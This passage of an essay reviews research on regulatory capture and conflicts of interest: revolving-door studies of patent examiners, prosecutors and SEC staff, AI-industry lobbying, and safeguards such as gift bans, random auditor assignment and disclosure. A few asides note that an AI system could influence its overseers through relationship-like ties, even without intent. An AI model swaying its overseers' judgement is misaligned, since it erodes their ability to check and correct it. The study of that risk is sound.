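Beim told the senators that the problem was a community in which regulators and bankers know one another, talk to one another and share an interest in banks. Few examiners, Beim said, go to work for the bank they have supervised. Another witness, the law professor Robert Hockett, had worked at the New York Fed and seen nothing like capture there. The Fed had even published Hockett's plan for relieving indebted homeowners, which the banking industry hated. But Hockett had never worked in bank examination, and had heard several stories from colleagues that sounded much like Segarra's.

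The report is good evidence that senior people at the New York Fed thought their institution discouraged dissent, because they had reason to defend it, although so soon after a crisis they were also under pressure to find something to fix. The report is much weaker evidence that the banks were responsible. Examiners who are afraid of contradicting their bosses will keep quiet whether or not the bosses are friendly with bankers. Beim himself saw both bureaucratic infighting and closeness to banks in the problems that journalists had reported. Diagnosing a culture also doesn't identify a decision that the culture changed, or show that the public would have gained from a different decision.

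### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone concludes that an industry has captured a regulator. The accuser should define the public interest specifically enough that the definition could be shown to be wrong. They should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's. Finally, they should provide evidence that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

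Carpenter and Moss think that people usually allege capture on much less evidence. Reporters describe inspectors at parties with oil company managers, or an official who leaves for a job with a firm that had benefited from the official's vote. They compare this to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim quarrel with his son a few days before the death. The police should talk to the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone.

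Stigler held that researchers should infer a policy's intended effects from its actual effects, which makes capture very easy to find. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation makes somebody richer, so researchers who look for winners will almost certainly find them. In one case, large textile firms stopped asking for changes to US limits on cotton dust once they had met them. The economist Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits could have lasted because they were popular, or because US law is hard to change.

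Perhaps no American case fully meets Carpenter and Moss's standard. The nearest they find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could enter the market until the government abolished it. Critics argued at the time that the board served the airlines, and few people now defend its record. Even in this case, they say, proof of what the industry did and intended "remains elusive".

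Regulatory capture is harder to identify when a regulator sincerely agrees with the industry. Suppose five officials approve a rule that exempts banks from state limits on late fees, and all five honestly believe it will make credit cheaper for everyone.

| Where the official got the belief | Effect on the public | Capture under the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research that was right | Good | No |
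| Independent research that was wrong | Bad | No |
| Misleading research that banks paid for to win the rule | Bad | Yes |
| Sound research that banks paid for to win the rule | Good | No |
| Banker friends who were not trying to persuade anyone | Bad | No |

The officials' sincerity makes no difference to any of the answers. What matters is what the banks did and how the rule turned out.

The official with the banker friends is the awkward case. The public loses as much as it does when banks pay for misleading research, and the official might have decided differently after hearing equally often from people who struggle with late fees. By the standard of better-informed judgement this is a distortion. Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, because they hold cultural capture to the same test as any other kind and the bankers had no such intent. Kwak accepts that cultural capture can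 fall outside their definition. Whether intent should matter depends on the purpose. Someone who accuses an industry of wrongdoing ought to show it, but the cardholders pay the fees either way. (An AI system might also influence its overseers without anything that people would agree to call intent.)

A dispute over late fees shows how hard the test is to apply. In the 1990s a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees that she said broke California law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Citibank's main regulator, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which would make them subject only to the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had based its card business. Twenty-five states backed Smiley and fifteen backed Citibank. In 1996 the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank.

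The regulator's decision to spare banks from fifty sets of fee rules looks like capture, but Kwak explains why that would be hard to prove. The decision might really have made credit cheaper, and the regulator might have reached its view simply by reading the statute. The later financial crisis doesn't show whether deregulation in general was a mistake by the standards of the time, because a reasonable policy can turn out badly.

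The public interest is clearer where a law has defined it. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that researchers could look to statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Kwak has a stronger example by that measure. A 1994 law against abusive mortgages covered certain kinds of loan by any lender, yet the Federal Reserve chose not to examine the nonbank lenders it oversaw. This is good evidence of a shift away from the public interest, but it still doesn't show that the lenders caused it.

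Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real capture, but they accept this because they think false alarms are more common and encourage the belief that regulation is hopeless. Kwak wrote in a blog post about the book that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from ordinary ideology (*Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, 2013), and later conceded that regulatory decisions always have too many possible causes (*Cultural Capture in Black and White*, 2016). But Kwak argues that ignoring an influence because nobody can isolate it would leave agencies protected against bribery and little else. That seems right. An agency can take modest precautions without proof that friendships have already changed a decision, though it would need much better evidence before accusing anyone.

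### AI companies and AI policy

Critics have accused AI companies of capturing the governments that might regulate them. This would be ordinary capture, because the interested parties would be the companies rather than their AI systems.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues report 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

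| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials see | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Companies set the agenda when they decide what the argument is about, for example by presenting regulation as a way to lose a race with China. A former congressional staffer said companies also prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than anyone else. Companies might control information by publishing less about how they built a new model. As for status, one interviewee thought politicians liked to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

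Most of the interviewees worried about regulation that was too weak or absent, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. They were therefore mainly concerned with corrosive capture. None of them suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as bank regulators had with banks, but there were hardly any AI regulators at the time.

Most of the experts interviewed did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so that judgement is now old. The counts show which channels the experts had noticed, so a channel that is hard to see might get few mentions. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation. Until people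 agree on how to weigh these goals, it will be hard to say which policies depart from the public interest.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that enable capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were from Reuters. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and what counts as knowledge, and violations or contentious readings of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Companies and governments most often justified such conduct by arguing that regulation stifles innovation.

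Birhane and colleagues call on policymakers to treat the situation as an emergency, but say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count depends on what journalists chose to report, and it includes conduct that would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition on its own. For example, a company that breaks copyright law hasn't captured a regulator unless it also changes how the regulator writes or enforces the rules.

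## What future and former employers do to regulators' judgement

Capture is hard to prove partly because friendships and beliefs leave few records. Job changes are easier to study because records show the date and both employers. Researchers can look up where an official worked before and after government, and compare the official's decisions about those employers with decisions about everyone else.

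Michael Loucks, a federal prosecutor in Boston, won a record $2.3 billion settlement from the drug company Pfizer. A year after leaving the prosecutor's office, he joined a large law firm and began representing drug companies. Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, cite his move as an example of the revolving door, the movement of people in either direction between a regulator and the firms it regulates or, in this case, the lawyers who defend those firms.

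People may object to moves between regulators and industry for different reasons. An official might go easy on firms in the hope of a job, or on a former employer out of loyalty or habit. Firms also hire former officials for their expertise and contacts, which may involve no favour.

| Mechanism | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of a job in industry | Official is lenient toward firms that might hire them | Leniency ends, because the person no longer makes official decisions |
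| Loyalty to a former employer | Person works in industry and has no official decisions to make | New official is lenient toward the old employer, less so as years pass |
| Value of expertise and contacts | Official builds up skills, perhaps by being strict, or cultivates colleagues | New employer gains from what the former official knows, or from access to old colleagues |

Firms seem to gain from hiring former officials. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) found that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6%, relative to their industry, on the day they announced such a hire. Emery and Faccio, in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found that firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left within the previous two years. They attribute this to the regulators' knowledge, although regulators who left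 recently also have the freshest contacts. Contacts clearly matter in lobbying. Miller and Curry cite a study which found that lobbyists who had once worked for a politician lost 24% of their revenue when that politician left office, though they presumably knew as much about legislation as before.

All of these gains come after the official has left, so they don't show how the official behaved in office.

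### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. Most inventors hire a law firm to deal with the examiners. Many examiners leave after a few years to join one of these firms. A patent attorney there can start on as much as $160,000 a year, while an examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000.

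*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to their examiners and to those examiners' later employers. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

The study accounts for some examiners being more generous to everybody and some firms filing better applications. Suppose an examiner grants 60% of all applications, and a certain firm's applications succeed at the average rate. If the examiner grants 69% of that firm's applications and later joins it, the extra 9 points count toward the estimate. The examiner can't have picked out the firm's best applications, because the office assigns applications within each technical group more or less at random.

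An innocent explanation could be that an examiner happens to receive a run of good applications from one firm, grants them, and comes away wanting to work there. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann excluded the hiring firm's applications and looked at those from nearby firms. An examiner who hopes to move to Chicago can't know which firm there will have a vacancy, so it makes sense to stay on good terms with several. With the strictest controls, examiners' grant rate was 5.0 percentage points higher for other firms in their future employer's postal area, compared with 8.5 points higher for the employer itself.

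Favouritism toward future employers also followed the job market, averaging 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years, when firms hired few examiners. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, and tended to end up working there. They had chosen where to study before they saw any applications, so the applications can't have created their preference for the area. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such generosity, which counts against simple loyalty to the area as the explanation.

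Extra patents would do no harm if examiners were usually too strict. To measure quality, Tabakovic and Wollmann counted how often later patents cited each one. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations than others. They also tended to be broader, because the examiners had insisted on fewer qualifying words in the main claim. Citations are a rough measure, and a rarely cited invention may still deserve a patent. But the size of the gap suggests that examiners' judgement was distorted rather than better informed, and that they approved applications they would have refused from a firm with no job to offer.

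Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a patent examiner may favor a firm without any deal, just to avoid annoying someone they may soon ask for a job.

### Prosecutors with an eye on private practice

Federal prosecutors have more to gain from moving. One with ten years' experience earns at most about $190,000, while partners who share in the profits of a top law firm earn about $1.9 million. Miller and Curry followed 1,053 prosecutors who handled white-collar cases against companies in 16 districts between 2001 and mid-2025. Of these, 460 later went into private practice.

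Miller and Curry counted an outcome as lenient if the company avoided both a guilty plea and a trial, for example because the prosecutor dropped the case or agreed to suspend the charges. Companies had a 37% chance of a lenient outcome if the prosecutor later left for private practice and a 30% chance otherwise. Fines differed most when one of the country's 500 largest law firms defended the company. In those cases, fines averaged $49,000 with prosecutors who later left for private practice and $147,000 with other prosecutors.

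This evidence is weaker than the evidence on patents. Prosecutors are not randomly assigned to cases, and Miller and Curry did not match prosecutors' decisions to the particular firms that later hired them. The presence of a large law firm widened the gap in fines but did not clearly widen the gap in lenient outcomes. The best check uses the 6% of cases in which companies in the same case received different treatment. The underlying facts were much the same for companies in the same case, and future leavers were still 6 points more lenient.

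However, Miller and Curry say they can't rule out that people who go into private practice were more sympathetic to companies from the start. They also had no equivalent of patent citations, so they can't tell whether the lenient outcomes were wrong.

### When strictness advertises skill

The hope of a job can also make officials tougher. Suppose a law firm would pay an excellent lawyer $100,000 a year more than an average one, but can't tell from a CV who is excellent. Only an excellent lawyer can reliably build a case strong enough to charge a chief executive. A government lawyer who could win such a case but settles it for a small fine will look average and give up the extra $100,000. The law firm has little reason to resent the toughness, because its clients pay the fines and future clients will want a lawyer who knows how the government builds its strongest cases.

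deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested this idea on lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their data covered 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. They looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

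SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms did about as well as their colleagues on most measures, and collected more in cases where the SEC collected anything. The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile in how often a firm does this was associated with 28% more damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

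deHaan and colleagues argue against the explanation that the best lawyers simply win more and get better jobs. If it were right, good lawyers who joined other kinds of firm should have been tougher too, and they were not. Contrary to the main pattern, lawyers bound for specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if their future firm already employed many former SEC lawyers. Those are the circumstances in which a firm might value contacts more than skill. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

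Senior regulators show a similar pattern. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) covers people who led 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022, and reports that those with careers in industry enforced the rules more strictly. An earlier version of the study, *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024), put the difference at 53% more enforcement actions a year, after accounting for differences between agencies and between years.

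This is good evidence against the view that anyone with industry ties will be a soft regulator. It is less clear why these regulators are strict. The study counts regulators as revolving only if they worked in the private sector both before and after running the agency, so it can't separate the influence of an old job from the hope of a new one. Penalties can also take years, and the study credits each to whoever was in charge at the time.

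Strictness doesn't always serve the public. Agencies under these regulators were also 45% to 60% more likely to produce rules of above-average complexity. Duchin and colleagues suggest that regulators may be building "bureaucratic capital", meaning knowledge that firms will later pay for. If firms need a former regulator to explain a rule, the rule benefits former regulators whether or not it protects anyone.

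An official can also be strict on average while favouring a possible employer. Suppose an official is 10% tougher than colleagues in 95 of 100 cases, but 20% softer in the other five, which involve firms they would like to join. The official is 8.5% tougher on average, so a study of averages would show no sign of favouritism. Something like this may happen at the patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except when the applicant was a future or prospective employer.

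### What happens when the door closes

US law bars senior federal employees, for one year after they leave, from contacting their old agency on official business or advising foreign entities. The ban applies to anyone paid above a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used this threshold to test how much officials care about outside jobs while they are still in government. If they care, some will turn down a rise to stay below the threshold; otherwise, salaries should be spread smoothly across it.

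In a later account of their research, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao report salaries clustered just below the ban's threshold at 33 agencies. They estimate that 49% of staff there respond to the ban, giving up an average of $6,400 a year. The 2023 version found clusters at 13 agencies and put the share at 32%, so the exact figures depend on the method. Evidence from the SEC supports the view that the ban causes the clusters, since the agency was exempt until 2013 and its cluster appeared only in 2014.

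After the exemption ended, SEC lawyers paid above the threshold stepped up their enforcement. This fits poorly with the theory that lawyers are strict mainly to advertise themselves, because those with worse prospects outside government would have less reason to do so. This result and the findings of deHaan and colleagues could both be true if leniency affects which cases lawyers bring. deHaan and colleagues could study only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges, so they would have missed any lawyer who let a firm off before that point and then fought hard in the remaining cases.

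Restrictions may also discourage people from joining an agency by limiting their later careers. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model of officials' career choices to estimate both effects.

| Policy | Change in leniency | Change in the supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the one-year ban to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Abolish the ban | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Double the chance of catching lenient officials | −50% | −4.1% |

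Changing the length of the ban has little effect in the model, partly because officials can avoid the ban by keeping their pay down. The earlier version estimated that a two-year ban would reduce leniency by 2.7%, about five times the current version's estimate. Because the two estimates differ so much, the direction of the trade-off is more trustworthy than its size.

The SEC originally defended its exemption by saying that the ban made recruitment difficult. In 2013, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, the agency said it no longer had this problem. Stricter limits could still do harm. PBS described research that found the most educated bank regulators stayed for the shortest time. The researchers argued that the prospect of leaving may help agencies hire better people. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn against banning patent examiners from the jobs that suit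 them best. If the examiners who leave are better at most of their work, the patent office could lose some of its most capable staff under a ban.

### Reviewing the old firm's clients

Loyalty to a former employer is harder to study, since agencies often keep new recruits away from the firms they have just left. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) examines a less direct tie. The SEC reviews companies' financial statements, and many of its reviewers used to work for one of the Big Four accounting firms, which audit most public companies. A reviewer who came from Deloitte may therefore have to check accounts that Deloitte has approved, and an error in them would reflect badly on Deloitte.

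The researchers collected the work histories of more than 250 SEC accountants and the results of over 19,000 reviews. Some companies later corrected their accounts, which showed that the reviewers had had an error to find. In the 2024 working paper, review teams that included someone from the company's audit firm were about 30% less likely to catch such errors. The study was later published in *The Accounting Review* (2026). According to *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, an article from the McCombs School of Business, teams with such a tie caught 16% to 19% of errors, compared with 32% for teams without one.

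Reviewers with ties asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that later proved wrong, and their comments were less likely to lead to a correction. The effect was strongest in their first three to five years at the SEC and then tapered off. It was also weaker among reviewers who had worked elsewhere between the accounting firm and the SEC.

One of the researchers writes in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that the bias appears even without a personal stake or a continuing relationship, and fades as old professional identities weaken. This resembles cultural capture. Some reviewers may hope to return to their old firm, but that hope should matter more as they get closer to leaving. The effect is instead strongest soon after they arrive.

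Shared training could produce much the same result without any loyalty to a former employer. Someone who learned accounting at Deloitte may see nothing odd in a calculation that any Deloitte auditor would have made. That would explain why reviewers didn't ask some questions, but it explains less well why those who asked the right question accepted a poor answer.

By contrast, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. But their sample had only 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case, and they did not separately test cases involving the lawyers' old firms.

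The SEC seems to be aware of the problem, but it seems to keep new accountants away from their old firms' clients only briefly. Accountants had a 3% chance of reviewing a company that their old firm had audited in their first year, and a 25% chance in their second. A longer gap would pass some reviews to colleagues without limiting anyone's later career, so it should deter fewer recruits than a ban on future jobs. Toynbee notes that it could still be difficult for an agency with few staff.

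### Influence that needs a salary and influence that does not

The findings on patent examiners, prosecutors and SEC trial lawyers concern incentives, as do the salaries just below the threshold. The effects should mostly disappear if nobody can offer a job, though perhaps not entirely. Patent examiners still favoured their future employers by 7.4 points in years when firms were hiring little, perhaps because the examiners were thinking further ahead or had come to know people at the firm. The study of agency heads mixes past and future jobs, so it doesn't show how much of their strictness depends on a future salary.

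The SEC filing reviews are the clearest evidence of influence through a relationship. Former colleagues may influence officials who stay in government in a similar way, since they are paid to call the officials, who earn nothing extra for answering.

An AI system has no job to offer its overseers, so the evidence on relationships is more relevant to it than the evidence on job prospects, but there is much less of it. The accountants in the filing reviews had once belonged to the firms whose work they checked, which is a closer tie than most people have with a tool or a supplier. Their favouritism faded after they left those firms, and the study can't show whether it would have faded if they had kept working with them every day.

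## Which safeguards have reduced influence

The SEC's accountants lost most of their bias toward their old firms, but this took several years, so an agency or hospital that wants better decisions sooner needs another safeguard. Lengthening the ban on industry jobs seems to do little. The alternatives are to limit contact with the interested party, change who selects and pays the decision-maker, publish industry payments, or provide information from someone with nothing to sell. Some of these work only if physicians or officials resist an influence they know about, while others reduce the influence itself.

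### Limiting gifts and visits

A hospital that bans free lunches may also get fewer sales visits, since representatives have less reason to come if they can't feed anyone. The largest test of such rules comes from 19 US academic medical centres that restricted sales visits between 2006 and 2012. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) compared changes in prescribing by 2,126 physicians at these centres with those of 24,593 similar physicians who faced no such rules.

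The data covered 16 million prescriptions in eight classes of drug. Before the rules, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. The rules were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points in that share, while unpromoted drugs gained 0.84 points. The fall was statistically significant in six classes, but not for diabetes drugs or antipsychotics.

Eleven of the 19 centres regulated gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and had explicit ways of enforcing the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of those 11 centres, but at only one of the eight that lacked at least one of these elements. If the type of policy made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 50. But the centres chose their own policies, and those willing to police their physicians may also have encouraged generics in other ways. Centres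 with few physicians were also less likely to show a significant change, whatever their rules.

Larkin told Carnegie Mellon University that none of the 19 centres kept representatives out completely (Rea, 2017, *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*). The most common rule was a ban on meals and other small gifts. Larkin thought the gifts themselves probably matter, since prescribing changed even where representatives could still come and talk. This evidence is useful but doesn't settle whether gifts matter on their own, because many centres also limited access, and representatives may have come less often once they couldn't bring lunch.

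Opioid painkillers provide a second test. *The Impact Of Academic Medical Center Policies Restricting Direct-To-Physician Marketing* (Eisenberg, Stone and colleagues, 2020) studied 85 centres between 2013 and 2016. Bans on sales representatives were associated with a 4.7% fall in the volume of opioids prescribed, and requirements to disclose conflicts of interest with a 2.5% fall. The volume fell 8.8% at centres that had both policies and also restricted gifts and paid speaking or consulting. Other researchers still need to repeat this work. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten US studies of painkiller prescribing, and all the evidence on marketing restrictions came from a single study.

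Less prescribing isn't always better. US physicians were prescribing too many opioids, so the rules probably prevented some harm, but they may also have left some patients in pain. Eisenberg and colleagues had no data on individual patients and called for research on this. Marketing restrictions can also delay the use of new drugs. The review *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* reports that places with such restrictions adopted new medicines later, and that gift restrictions had a larger effect than disclosure in one high-quality study. The delay hurts patients if the new drug is better than the old one, but protects them if the new drug has dangers that take a few years to emerge.

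### Choosing and paying the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about $480 for an audit. Measuring everything properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around $800. An auditor who did all the work would lose about $320, and might also lose the client if the results were bad.

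The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at a randomly chosen half of 473 factories for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of $900 from a central fund instead of a fee from the factory.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
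4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received $700 per audit and the most accurate half received $1,050.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. The contrast was clearest for the soot and dust in boiler chimneys. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where a false reading would look compliant without attracting attention.

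| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Repeat readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%, but did not end misreporting, as the table shows.

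Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at factories under the new system, so it had not simply attracted more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones released less water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The size of the average fall depends partly on a few factories that were extremely dirty under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

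This evidence is stronger than that from the hospital studies because factories were assigned to the new system at random, and the researchers measured the pollution itself as well as the auditors' reports. But they introduced the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor on a flat fee can still take bribes from the factory. If the factory still chooses the auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when their readings are checked.

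Two comparisons, neither randomised, hint at the effects of the new system's separate parts. At factories under the new system, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system factories after learning that someone had repeated their readings at one of them.

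The Gujarat auditors often made up numbers, and they must have known it. A physician influenced by lunches or an accountant loyal to an old firm usually doesn't know they are biased, so a bonus for honesty wouldn't change what they do. A bonus for accuracy might make them more careful, but it requires a correct answer to compare with theirs, and no instrument can show two weeks later which prescription was right. Random assignment seems more likely to carry over, because it stops an interested party from picking someone sympathetic and makes a long friendship less likely, whether or not anyone is dishonest. Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

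The way physicians are paid can create a conflict of interest even when no outsider offers a gift. Larkin and the economist George Loewenstein, who also worked on the hospital study, have argued for paying physicians a salary instead of a fee for each service. A salary would have given the cancer specialists who earned more from more expensive drugs less reason to choose them.

### Rotating the auditor

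Gujarat's old audit system barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of any auditor it caught submitting false reports. Duflo and colleagues still found that nearly three in ten readings were falsely reported as compliant. Rotating auditors did not remove the incentive to misreport, because the next firm also depended on factories for its fees and gained from seeming lenient.

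Rotation should do more against influence that grows out of a relationship, because a new official hasn't had years of friendly meetings with the company. But the new official also knows less about the company's work. This matters little when measuring chimney smoke, since any qualified team can follow the standard procedure. But if a bank examiner needs a year to understand how a bank calculates its risks, an examiner with a three-year limit would spend a third of the posting learning, mostly from the bank's own staff. Rotation would then weaken the friendship but increase the examiner's dependence on the bank for information.

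In the United States, three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of mandatory rotation when Congress was reforming company auditing in 2002, but the law that passed did not include it.

### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosing conflicts of interest might protect people by letting them discount biased advice. It might also lead advisers to avoid conflicts they would be embarrassed to disclose. Laboratory studies have found little evidence that discounting protects people, but more evidence that embarrassment leads advisers to avoid conflicts.

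*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which participants guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for more accurate guesses. An adviser with better information suggested a value to each guesser, but in some versions the adviser earned more if the guess was too high. When guessers were told of this conflict, they discounted the advice, but advisers also exaggerated more. The discount was too small to make up for the added exaggeration, so advisers earned more and guessers earned less than they did without disclosure.

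Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect the recipient to discount their advice. They may also feel that the disclosure makes bias more acceptable, which psychologists call moral licensing. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a follow-up study in which participants did judge misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had first disclosed the conflict.

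Sah and Loewenstein (2014) got a similar result in *Nothing to Declare*, using a large grid with 409 filled dots. Advisers knew the exact number, while the people they advised saw only nine positions on the grid. Advisers earned more if those people guessed too high.

| Average | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Number advisers recommended | 438 | 501 |
| Number the other person guessed | 423 | 509 |

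The people who learned about the conflict said they trusted the advice less, yet they ended up much further from the truth.

Disclosure can also make it socially awkward to refuse advice. In another experiment, advisers gained if the other person chose the worse of two prize draws. Of the people whose advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% chose it when they didn't know about the conflict and 81% when the adviser told them. They didn't want to suggest that the adviser was corrupt, or to seem unwilling to help. They were less likely to follow the bad advice if they heard about the conflict from someone else, had time to think, or could choose in private. Open Payments should therefore put less pressure on patients than hearing about a conflict from the physician in person, because they can look up the physician at home.

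Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that many of these studies made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. Patients don't get that clue from a physician who sincerely believes in a drug.

In all of these experiments, the advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. Physicians can decline a free lunch, so Sah and Loewenstein repeated the dots experiment but let advisers choose between a payment scheme that rewarded high guesses and one that rewarded accurate guesses. When the choice was secret, 63% accepted the conflict. When they had to disclose it, 33% did, and the share of people who guessed to within ten dots of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. Among the advisers who refused the conflict, 74% gave an ethical reason. In a third experiment, university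 alumni accepted the conflict in 39% of cases when it was secret, 23% when they could choose whether to disclose it, and 16% when they had to disclose it.

Disclosure laws have had a similar effect outside the laboratory. In 2009 Massachusetts began requiring companies to report their payments to physicians. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) compared prescribing in Massachusetts and four other states, using four years of records from 5,730 physicians. After the law, Massachusetts physicians prescribed fewer brand-name drugs than expected from prescribing in the other four states. The fall came mainly from physicians who had prescribed many brand-name drugs before the law, and it was largest for drugs with big sales forces.

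The fall began before the state had published any of the data, so patients and hospital managers can't have caused it by reading about the payments. Chao and Larkin suggest that some physicians changed what they accepted or prescribed to avoid looking biased. That matches the behavior of the advisers who turned down a conflict they would have had to disclose. But Massachusetts restricted gifts and meals under the same law, so disclosure may explain only part of the fall.

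UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reports that prescriptions of marketed drugs fell by about 4%, but that the physicians who received the most in payments did not change their prescribing significantly.

The economists Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda studied the same law and found that prescriptions fell for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics, according to INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing*. In the early version of their study covered by Medical Xpress' *Doctors write fewer prescriptions* (2017), prescriptions of generic statins fell by 38% to 46%, about ten times the figure from Chao and Larkin's study, and those of brand-name drugs fell by even more. A drop that size would mean that a great many patients went without common drugs, so the direction of the effect is more believable than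 its size.

The fall in generic prescriptions is also odd because makers of generics generally don't pay physicians. Manchanda thought that physicians who were watching themselves might be prescribing too little. Chao and Larkin also found no rise in generic prescriptions to match the fall in brand-name prescriptions. They suggest that some patients had been getting drugs they didn't need, or switched to over-the-counter products. Telling which explanation is right would require data on the patients.

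The national database has not ended payments either. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2017) found in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* that heavier prescribers still received high speaking and consulting fees after the database began. US drug companies paid physicians $3.6 billion in 2019, according to the paper's published version (2021).

### Visits from people with nothing to sell

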